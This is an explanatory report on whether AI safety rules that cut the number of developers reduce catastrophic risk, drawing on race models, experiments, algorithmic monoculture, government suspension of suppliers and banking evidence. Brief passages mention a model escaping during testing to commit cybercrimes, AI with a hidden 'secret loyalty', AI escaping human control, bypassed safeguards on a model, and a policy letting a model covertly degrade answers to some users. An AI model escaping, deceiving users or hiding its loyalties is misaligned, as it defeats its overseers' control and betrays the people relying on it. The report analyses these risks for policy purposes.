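If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. A shortcut improves a team's chances of winning as much with five teams as with two, but each of the five wins only a fifth of the time, so it suffers less often from its own carelessness.

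Lowering enmity between teams can improve safety as much as reducing the number of teams. If enmity (e) falls to 0.2, even five teams take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging their projects.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows the capabilities of all teams. The table uses their formulas with e = 1.

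| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 10 | Five teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Skill has the largest effect on the risk. When it matters ten times as much as precautions, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins, so few teams do it. Information about the teams' abilities increases the risk, because a team that knows it is weak will cut precautions to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close will cut them to stay ahead.

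More teams make the race safer in one case, when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The number of teams matters only because adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the top two. When µ is 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five.

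A compliance cost usually removes the weakest companies first. If the three weakest of five teams leave, the leader's lead over the second team stays the same, so the risk is still 83%. The table's 67% applies to two teams drawn at random, not to the two strongest of five. A law that imposes such a cost could still reduce race pressure later by keeping out a newcomer that would have caught up with the leaders, as Anthropic did.

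### Why companies race when they expect to lose

Companies may race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even if they would prefer that nobody built it. AGI could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that compete to build it and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed amount of resources is split among more companies, more of the total goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

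Above a critical number of companies, each expects AGI to do it more harm than good, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

Suppose that AGI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, whoever builds it. A disaster would cost each company $100 billion, and a safe AGI would earn the winner $60 billion. Even a company certain to win would expect to lose $20 billion, so it would rather nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, the company would expect to lose $50 billion by staying out and $35 billion by racing with an even chance of winning.

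This company would benefit from a rule that stopped everyone, including itself. It therefore has a selfish reason to support common rules other than shutting out competitors, and it could sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita making this point about AI companies' public calls for regulation. This makes a company's lobbying weaker evidence of regulatory capture, though a company could want both a slower race and fewer rivals.

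In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of companies. Below the critical number, companies with more resources can spend more on safety as well as speed, and the risk falls. Above it, the risk rises. A tax or a limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few companies. It is hard to tell whether today's market is above or below the critical number, because nobody knows how large the prize or the danger is.

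Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a worse disaster would not deter such a race. In the example above, racing is $15 billion better than staying out whether a disaster costs the company $100 billion or $1 trillion, because the chance of disaster is the same whether or not the company races. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy AI at an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse. His remedies include making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm, and sharing the prize. If the winner had to give half of its $60 billion to the loser, the company in the example would gain nothing by racing.

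Tan's result depends on the company's choice having no effect on the chance of disaster. Suppose instead that its entry raises the chance from 50% to 60%. If a disaster costs $100 billion, the company still races, because it expects to lose $48 billion by entering and $50 billion by staying out. If a disaster costs $1 trillion, it stays out, because it expects to lose $588 billion by entering and $500 billion by staying out. Tan also notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful conclusion with a 2025 model in which players decide whether to race before the race begins, and can sustain mutual restraint if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

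### How much difference one competitor makes

The assumption of a fixed pool of resources is questionable, since a new AI company usually brings in new money and chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead assumes that each lab keeps its own computing power however many rivals it has. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but faster research leaves less time to learn about safety, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all.

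| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common limit on research | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for three labs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three labs would choose to spend 50% on research. The other rows follow from the model and are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting how likely a catastrophe is.

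A lab in the model accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. In the second term, κ is the advantage of arriving a month earlier and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The required reduction is 5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. A monopolist would be in no hurry, because its required reduction would be only 0.25%, the same as under the common limit.

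Going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while the common limit lowers it by 69 points. A safety law that required such a limit could therefore do far more good through the limit itself than by removing a competitor, but the limit would have to apply to every lab. If only one of the three slowed to the common pace, its rivals would cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57%.

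Current safety rules do not limit speed, and neither does the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Gan estimates that, without a speed limit, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6% if every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%. Removing one lab would lower it by about as much. In this estimate, the labs respond to the lower danger by racing faster, using 75% of their computing power for capability research instead of 50%. The chance of catastrophe would fall further if they did not.

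These results depend heavily on the size of the prize for arriving early. With three labs, the chance of catastrophe would be 49% if arriving early mattered half as much, and 12% if it did not matter at all. Gan also assumes that adding a lab does not make the industry more dangerous at a given speed. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, more labs can make each one slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

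Openness could weaken race pressure without reducing the number of competitors. If labs published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the same pace as under the common limit. In practice, labs would keep some work private or publish it late, and foreign developers could also read what they published. Publishing only model weights would have a weaker effect, because a rival could use the model without learning how to train it.

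### Races with no finish line

In late 2026, three leading companies sell competing models and customers can switch between them, so the market does not look like a contest for a single prize. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a market more like this one. Two companies earn profits continuously, and each can see what the other is doing and speed up or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, where 1 is the fastest that a company can develop AI. Whenever the leading company's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

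A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant, λ, whenever capability is ahead of safety. The outcome depends on how λ compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

If λ is below the first cutoff, companies that start level cannot sustain restraint, so they race. If λ is above the second, restraint is an equilibrium but an all-out race is not. Between the cutoffs, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research is faster, with g at 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make the companies hold back.

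Greater danger therefore encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Tan's, because a leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reduce the danger by pausing, and its rival may then hold back too. Even in the restrained equilibrium, a company that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader pauses to let it catch up only if capability is not too far ahead of safety. Otherwise the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

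Secrecy makes restraint harder. If companies can see only each other's released models, one can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint may last only if the delay between developing and releasing a model is short.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to one another. AI companies make safety decisions repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably more relevant to disclosure laws. Requiring companies to promptly reveal the capabilities of their internal models could help rivals hold back. California's quarterly summaries of internal risks would do little to help, because companies send them to the state and need not show how capable the models are.

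### What people do in an experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in a race. The researchers paired participants recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 people from 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

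A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. The chance was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen it, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser did not face this risk.

These rules strongly reward a small lead. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90% and the other player always chooses safety. A player who also always chooses safety can expect 59 points. A player who makes one unsafe choice has only a 10% chance of losing everything and otherwise wins the whole prize, which raises the expected total to about 99.

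The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. Participants chose unsafe development no less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. In later, exploratory analysis, if the players were level and a participant had just chosen safety, the odds of that participant next making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just made one.

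People who were behind also took more risks. When both players had just chosen safety, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. This result is fragile, because it was statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for first-round choices. It also seems to reverse when a player had just made an unsafe choice and the opponent a safe one. In that case, the player's odds of another unsafe choice rose slightly with their lead.

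Still, the experiment gives some support to the idea that the gap between rivals matters as well as their number. A law that held back the company in second place, as the $10 billion threshold held back medium-sized banks, might make that company more willing to cut corners. Every race had two players, so the experiment cannot show whether fewer competitors would make people more careful. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect rivals and the public too.

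A follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), used AI models as players and included larger races. It compared 60 records of play from each of seven models with the play of 340 of the human participants. In the first five rounds of two-player races, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

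In races with three to five players, adding competitors did not consistently make the models more or less careful. The effect of position in the race also varied. With no personality specified, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the researchers told it to play a company executive with a high appetite for risk, it made unsafe choices 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was leading.

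The models may not have understood the game. The researchers tested one other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. The study is therefore weak evidence about how competition affects AI models, and even weaker evidence about how it affects the companies that make them.

### When competition rewards safety

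Competition can also make companies more careful, because customers may leave a supplier whose product fails. Tsoy models this effect among companies that use one developer's AI in their own products, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. A mistake by the chatbot raises an agency's costs and helps its rivals, so each agency has a reason to make its version safer. In the model, the companies together spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

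However, more competitors do not necessarily mean safer products. Suppose that the companies' products are fairly similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), that doubling the safety training data halves the cost of accidents, and that the developer adds little safety training of its own. Tsoy's formulas then imply that two competing companies choose a safety level 15% above the one that would maximise industry profit with two companies, and five choose a level 53% above the one that would maximise it with five. But the five choose a level about 17% lower than the two do, because each company sells less and gains less from avoiding accidents.

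The developer that supplies the model may spend too little on safety. Its safety work helps every company that uses the model, but it bargains with each one separately and receives only part of the benefit in fees. It has more reason to invest when it has more customers, since the same work helps them all. Strong competition among companies that use AI is therefore compatible with having few developers, and may even lead those developers to spend more on safety.

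Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk, and the mechanism probably works less well for that kind of risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt other people. Customers can avoid a product they think could hurt them, but they have much less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes, and the victims may never have bought anything from its developer.

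Customers also have to notice a problem before they can punish a company for it. They will complain within days about a chatbot that gives bad advice, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon may seem safe to them until somebody uses it for that. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, finds that reputation generally encourages companies to take care, but less so as competition increases.

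Fixed costs can make the problem worse. Suppose that a $300 million safety programme would raise a developer's revenue by 2%. If two developers share a $40 billion market equally, each gains $400 million and has a reason to pay for the programme, but if five share it equally, each gains only $160 million, which is less than the programme costs. Trout reports the same general result from research on product safety, where more competition reduces each company's output and so its return on safety research.

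Customers therefore give developers a good reason to prevent common, visible failures, but that reason may disappear if customers have nobody else to buy from. Customers give developers much less reason to prevent rare catastrophes, where race pressure matters more. A more concentrated market could therefore become better at avoiding catastrophes and worse at avoiding everyday harm. A later section examines some evidence on both from other industries.

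### Rivals beyond the law's reach

A national law may remove domestic competitors and leave foreign ones in the race. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, with µ and e both 1, going from four teams to two lowers the risk of disaster from 75% to 50%. If there is also a foreign team that the law cannot affect, the number of teams falls from five to three and the risk from 80% to 67%. The foreign team roughly halves the benefit, even though it is no stronger than the others.

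Gan leaves out foreign rivals, so the 6% chance of catastrophe under a common limit depends on the limit binding every competitor that matters. If foreign labs could continue at full speed, domestic labs that slowed to 0.06% would soon fall behind. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, in which case restraint would depend on whether each country could see the other's unreleased models. A RAND model of an international race suggests that countries' incentives will continue to favour faster development.

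The importance of foreign rivals depends on how close they are. Suppose every team's capability is public, e is 1, and the leader is 0.1 ahead of a domestic rival and 0.4 ahead of a foreign one. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, so the risk of disaster is 90%. If a law drives out the domestic rival, the foreign rival becomes the nearest one, and the risk falls to 60%. But if the law also delays the leader enough to halve its lead over the foreign rival, the risk falls only to 80%.

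A delay would shrink the leader's advantage less if it also applied to foreign companies that wanted to sell in the same country. This would put some pressure on Chinese developers that depend on foreign customers, but it could not stop them from training more capable models at home or publishing the weights there.

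## How concentration can make AI less safe

If there were fewer AI developers, they might race less, but the market could still be more dangerous. One flaw could affect more people, and governments might hesitate to suspend a supplier they depend on. Fewer researchers would be looking for problems, and the few people in control of the best AI could abuse it. On the other hand, each additional capable developer could release a dangerous model or let someone steal it.

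### Shared failures

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that make the same mistakes. If one employer's software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant can normally try another employer, but if every employer uses the same software, the applicant gets no interviews. Similarly, a criminal who learns to trick one bank's AI model can use the trick on every bank that has the same model.

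A shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would, because the mistakes coincide. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised this problem in 2021, according to the summary in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). In an example from *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024), programmers who get similar code from the same AI assistants may introduce similar security flaws at several large companies.

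*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates how much capital AI agents that handle money need to cover their losses in all but the worst 1% of cases. In its model of 256 agents, each needs $153 if their failures are independent, but $782 if they share one underlying model, because many of them then fail together.

This is a good argument against everyone using one model, but more companies may not bring much more variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, each with three wrong answers to choose from, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Coming from the same company raised this agreement by only about 2 percentage points, though it made a larger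 difference, about 7 points, on a second set of questions. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had made them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all of them use one model, the same 75% of applicants get no interviews. When 20 employers each chose a model at random, about 20% of applicants got none, although some of them were probably unsuitable for the job. If the employers' decisions about applicants had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%. Using several models greatly reduced the share of applicants with no interviews. Whether the models came from one company or many mattered much less, so a monopolist that offered several different models could provide some of the same protection.

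*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulated financial trading. The researchers removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then measured the correlation between what remained. It was higher between more capable models, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. They tested only seven models, so a few unusual ones could have affected the result.

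The benefit of variety depends on this correlation. If n models make errors of similar size with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error, as a fraction of one model's variance, is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

Averaging more forecasts reduces the error that is independent between models, but not the error they share. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the correlation was about 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. Ten copies of one model were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten models from different families to about 2.2.

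Suppose that each developer offers one model, users divide equally among them, and ρ is 0.40. The fraction is then 0.52 with five developers, 0.60 with three, and 1 with one. Going from five developers to three raises the variance by 15%, and going from three to one raises it by a further 67%. Most of the protection comes from having a few developers instead of one, so a law that removed the fifth would weaken it only slightly.

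Even these correlations may overstate how alike the models are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates of monoculture can almost disappear if the researcher chooses a different baseline or different models and questions. For example, some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two strangers who both got a question wrong would also give the same answer more than a third of the time.

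Models from different companies can also fail together because they receive the same bad information. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, AI traders kept prices close to the asset's true value when their information was accurate. The researchers then gave every trader commentary claiming that the estimate of this value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market of random traders. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly tested whether they followed instructions. But the result is still a plausible example of a failure that having more developers would not prevent.

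Sharing a model also has an advantage, because one correction can fix a flaw for everyone who uses it. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about insurers, and also warns that two suppliers' products may be built on the same model. Central correction works well for flaws noticed before they cause serious harm, but it doesn't help if a flaw causes a disaster the first time it appears, or if the flaw is in copies of an open-weight model that the developer cannot update.

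### Suppliers that are hard to suspend

A threat to suspend a faulty model gives its developer a reason to fix it only if the government would follow through. Suppose a regulator expects the model to cause $100 million of harm a month. If customers can switch to a rival, suspending the model might cost them $50 million a month, and the regulator should do it. If they have no alternative and would lose $300 million a month, the regulator may leave the model in use, and the developer has less reason to fix it.

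In 2026 the Pentagon moved to cut off an AI supplier it depended on. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), Anthropic had until recently supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose, and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump gave the military six months to stop using Claude, Anthropic's model. Two sources told CBS News that the military used Claude in strikes on Iran that began just after the Pentagon announced the cut-off.

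Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by mid-September. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) reports that the Pentagon finished the move more than a month after its deadline. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told Vincent that, regardless of the dispute, it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model".

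So dependence slowed the government down but did not stop it. The case is an imperfect test, because the dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and nobody had found the model to be unsafe. The Pentagon also had alternatives. Michael said that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. If Anthropic had been the only company with a capable model, the Pentagon would have had to choose between accepting its terms and going without.

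Citing national security, the government also ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals from using two of the most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It apparently did so because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). RANE (2026) reported that the company restored access to Fable on 1 July, after the government lifted the order.

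The order is evidence that governments will sometimes suspend a leading developer's models. But the decision was relatively easy, since customers could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors. The order also shows how one decision about one company can affect everyone who relies on it. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people used Fable, and thought the evidence was too weak to justify recalling it.

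Regulators also need several developers to compare. If one company says that a safety test is impractical while four others run it routinely, a regulator has good reason to doubt the claim. With a monopoly, the regulator has only the company's word and whatever it can test for itself. Anthropic relied on such a comparison when it defended Fable, arguing that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without anyone bypassing their safeguards. But comparison can also make careless practices look acceptable if every company in the industry shares them.

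However, a regulator with fewer companies to watch can watch each one more closely. An agency with 50 inspectors could assign 10 to each of five developers or 25 to each of two. With two developers, the agency could still make some comparisons between them, and it could also compare a new model with older ones. As with variety, most of the loss in comparison would come from going from two developers to one.

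### Fewer people looking for mistakes

Nobody knows which methods will make very capable AI safe, so it helps to have researchers trying different ones. Suppose each of five independent teams has a 20% chance of solving an important safety problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If a law left only two teams, the chance would fall to 36%. But the remaining teams would probably be larger, and if each had a 43% chance of success, together they would do as well as the original five.

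Money can make up for the loss of independent teams on some problems but not others. A large developer can pay for experiments on its best models that a small one could not afford, and it can run several research teams. It also gains more from a costly safety programme because it spreads the cost over more customers. But teams in one company share managers and often assumptions, and all of them may avoid research that would embarrass the company or delay its next model.

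Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), argues that safety depends on error correction. In medicine, aviation and engineering, he writes, progress came from people who could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Universities can barely access the most advanced AI systems, although they produced much of the research behind them. Konwinski wants a shared research centre with enough computing power to work at the frontier. He admits it could not match the largest companies' budgets, but thinks a smaller budget might lead it to methods those companies overlook.

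Outside researchers also depend on the companies they are supposed to check. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (Asawa and Gonzalez, 2026) points out that developers decide who may test a model, when they may test it, which questions they may study and how much they may publish. Most people who understand frontier models work for the developers, so policymakers have few independent experts to consult, which makes regulatory capture easier. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy under which Claude could have given worse answers, without disclosing it, to users who seemed to be training a competing model. An affected researcher would have been studying a model that behaved differently from the one other customers used. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism.

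These arguments support giving outsiders a right of access more than they support having more developers. Five secretive companies could exclude universities as completely as two. A law that guaranteed access to independent researchers could improve outside scrutiny even if the cost of complying drove a developer out of the market. More developers would still help in one way, by giving employees who object to a company's safety practices more places to go.

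Developers and researchers also use AI models to check other models, but similar models check each other poorly. Kim and colleagues had leading models grade other models' answers. When both models made the same mistake, the grader marked it as correct, so graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A market with one family of models would lack an independent AI grader. However, the most capable models from different companies also tend to share errors, so people would still have to check some answers even with several companies in the market.

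### Power in a few hands

Anyone seizing power illegally has always needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work, and would not refuse if the people controlling it had trained it to obey them. If several developers had equally capable AI, outsiders might notice the plot and have the means to resist it. If only one developer had AI that capable, a few of its leaders, or the government officials who supervised them, could gain an advantage nobody else could match.

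*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines the extreme case, in which the United States and its allies combine their efforts to build artificial general intelligence. It compares this with several competing projects in terms of race pressure, power and information security.

A single project would have no Western rival to race, but Forethought expects only a limited benefit from this, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could also slow several separate projects. Competition also gives companies reasons to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

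Combining Western computing power in a single American project could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. A longer lead might give it more time to be careful before its AI became dangerous. But China might respond by combining its own projects, and bureaucracy might slow the American one. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would also find it hard to pause it.

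Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. A single project would control more resources than any of several projects could. It could also keep its best model for itself, whereas competing companies have to sell theirs to keep their customers. It would work more closely with the government, so the two would be less able to restrain each other. If someone had trained the AI to serve a particular person while appearing to serve everyone (a "secret loyalty"), fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover it. The government could set limits on the project, but Forethought doubts they would hold once it was very powerful.

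A single AI project would have fewer systems to secure and more money and government help to secure them, though a very large project could have as many staff and buildings to protect as several smaller ones. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign governments might attack it earlier and more aggressively. Forethought thinks the model would be harder to steal, but thieves would make more effort to steal it. The added security would probably do more to stop criminals and weaker states than to stop China.

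The paper tentatively concludes that a single project would be worse overall because it would concentrate power, though it calls this very uncertain. It also suggests that the design of a project, or of the rules for several, matters much more than the number of projects.

Whether a single AI project would be safer overall depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Suppose a single project would reduce this risk by a fifth but add 5 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. If the original risk was 10%, the project would reduce it by 2 points, which is less than the risk it would add. If the original risk was 50%, the reduction would be 10 points, enough to outweigh the added risk.

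A safety law that reduced five leading developers to four would concentrate power far less than a single project would. The remaining companies would still compete for customers and could expose one another's abuses. The danger would be greater if the law left one developer well ahead of the rest, even if several others remained. Forethought suggests making such a leader sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, or sell the weights of weaker models to its rivals. Selling weights would spread power but also give thieves more places to steal them from.

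Competition does not always prevent the abuse of AI. Anthropic refused to remove its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon replaced it with other suppliers. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the government's blacklisting of the company, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Whatever the merits of this dispute, a government that wanted to misuse AI could get around one company's refusal more easily if other companies could supply it. A sole supplier could refuse more effectively, but everyone would depend on its judgment.

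### More developers, more chances of disaster

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several well-meaning developers can each build a model that is too dangerous to release. Each judges the danger for itself, and some will underestimate it. If four hold the model back and the fifth releases it, the public is exposed anyway. The decision therefore falls to the most optimistic developer, who is also likely to be the most mistaken.

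If each of n independent developers has a probability p of making a reckless release, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance for each developer | One developer | Two | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 49% | 67% | 89% |

The same formula applies to theft, since a thief needs to succeed against only one developer. It can also be used to roughly assess Forethought's worry that a single project would be a more attractive target. If each ordinary developer has a 5% chance of having its model stolen, a single project with a 15% chance would carry about the same risk as three ordinary developers combined.

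The unilateralist's curse is the best safety argument for concentration that does not depend on a race, but it makes strong assumptions. It assumes that developers make mistakes independently, which may not be true. If they all used the same flawed test, for example, they might all approve the same dangerous model, and five developers would be little more dangerous than one. Similarity between developers therefore weakens the curse, even though it makes shared failures worse. The argument also applies only to developers that can build something dangerous. Removing a startup whose models are no better than those anyone can download would barely reduce the risk.

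The effect of concentration also depends on whom a failure hurts. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw that hurts only its users. With one developer, there is a 5% chance that all users are hurt. With five independent developers of equal size, 5% of users are still hurt on average, but the chance that all of them are hurt at once is about 1 in 3 million. More developers are better in this case, because society can usually recover from a failure that affects a fifth of users. But if a single flawed release could start a pandemic, people would suffer whether or not they used the model, and the disaster would be more than four times as likely with five developers as with one.

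Which developer leaves the market can matter more than how many remain. Suppose four developers each have a 5% chance of a reckless release and a fifth has a 15% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one reckless release is 31%. It falls to 19% if the fifth developer leaves, but only to 27% if one of the others does. A compliance cost tends to remove the developer with the least money, which may not be the most reckless one.

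A rule that makes developers more careful could reduce risk as much as having fewer developers would. If it cut each of five developers' chance of a reckless release from 5% to 2%, the chance of at least one such release would fall from 23% to just under 10%, about the same as if three of the five had left the market.

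## Market structure and safety in banking, aviation, nuclear power and vehicle testing

Frontier AI has too short a history to show how the number of developers affects the chance of a catastrophe. Banks, airlines, nuclear plants and vehicle inspection stations have much longer records, and researchers have compared their safety under more and less competition. How far these records apply to AI depends partly on who suffers when a company is careless, whether its customers can see the risk, and how closely a regulator supervises it.

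### Banks

Economists disagree about whether competition makes banks riskier. The best-known argument that competition increases risk comes from a 1990 paper by Michael Keeley. The owners of a bank with large, secure profits have a lot to lose if it fails, so they avoid dangerous loans. Suppose a bank earns $100 million a year and its owners could sell it for $1 billion. A risky lending strategy would add $40 million to this year's expected profit, but it has a 5% chance of destroying the bank. The owners' expected loss is $50 million, so they reject the strategy. If competition halves the bank's profit and its value, the expected loss falls to $25 million and the strategy becomes worthwhile.

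Some historical evidence supports this. VoxEU's *Bank competition and stability* notes that systemic banking crises seem to have become more common after governments began deregulating banks in the late 1970s. But much else changed in the same decades, including how money moved between countries.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued the opposite in 2005. Banks with few competitors charge more for loans, they said, and higher interest rates encourage borrowers to take risks. Suppose a business borrows $100 and can choose between two projects. The safer one has a 98% chance of earning $12 before interest, and the riskier one has a 90% chance of earning $12.50. If the chosen project fails, the business defaults and its owner gets nothing. At an interest rate of 5%, the owner expects to keep $6.86 from the safer project and $6.75 from the riskier one. At 8%, the figures are $3.92 and $4.05,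 so the owner chooses the riskier project and the chance of default rises from 2% to 10%.

Competition would prevent those defaults, but it would also leave the bank with less income to cover the ones that still happen. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, added this effect to Boyd and De Nicoló's argument. Suppose a bank with no other reserves loses 45 cents of each dollar it has lent to a borrower who defaults. If it earns a margin of 5% on its other loans, it can survive a year in which 10% of its loans fail. With a margin of 1%, it can survive only about 2% failing. The margin would not matter if all loans failed together, because the bank would have no good loans to earn income from.

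Competition makes loans cheaper, which reduces defaults but also thins the margins that banks use to absorb losses. Martinez-Miera and Repullo found that these two effects together generally produce a U-shaped relation between competition and the risk of bank failure. A new competitor makes banks safer in a market with very few of them, but riskier in a market that already has many.

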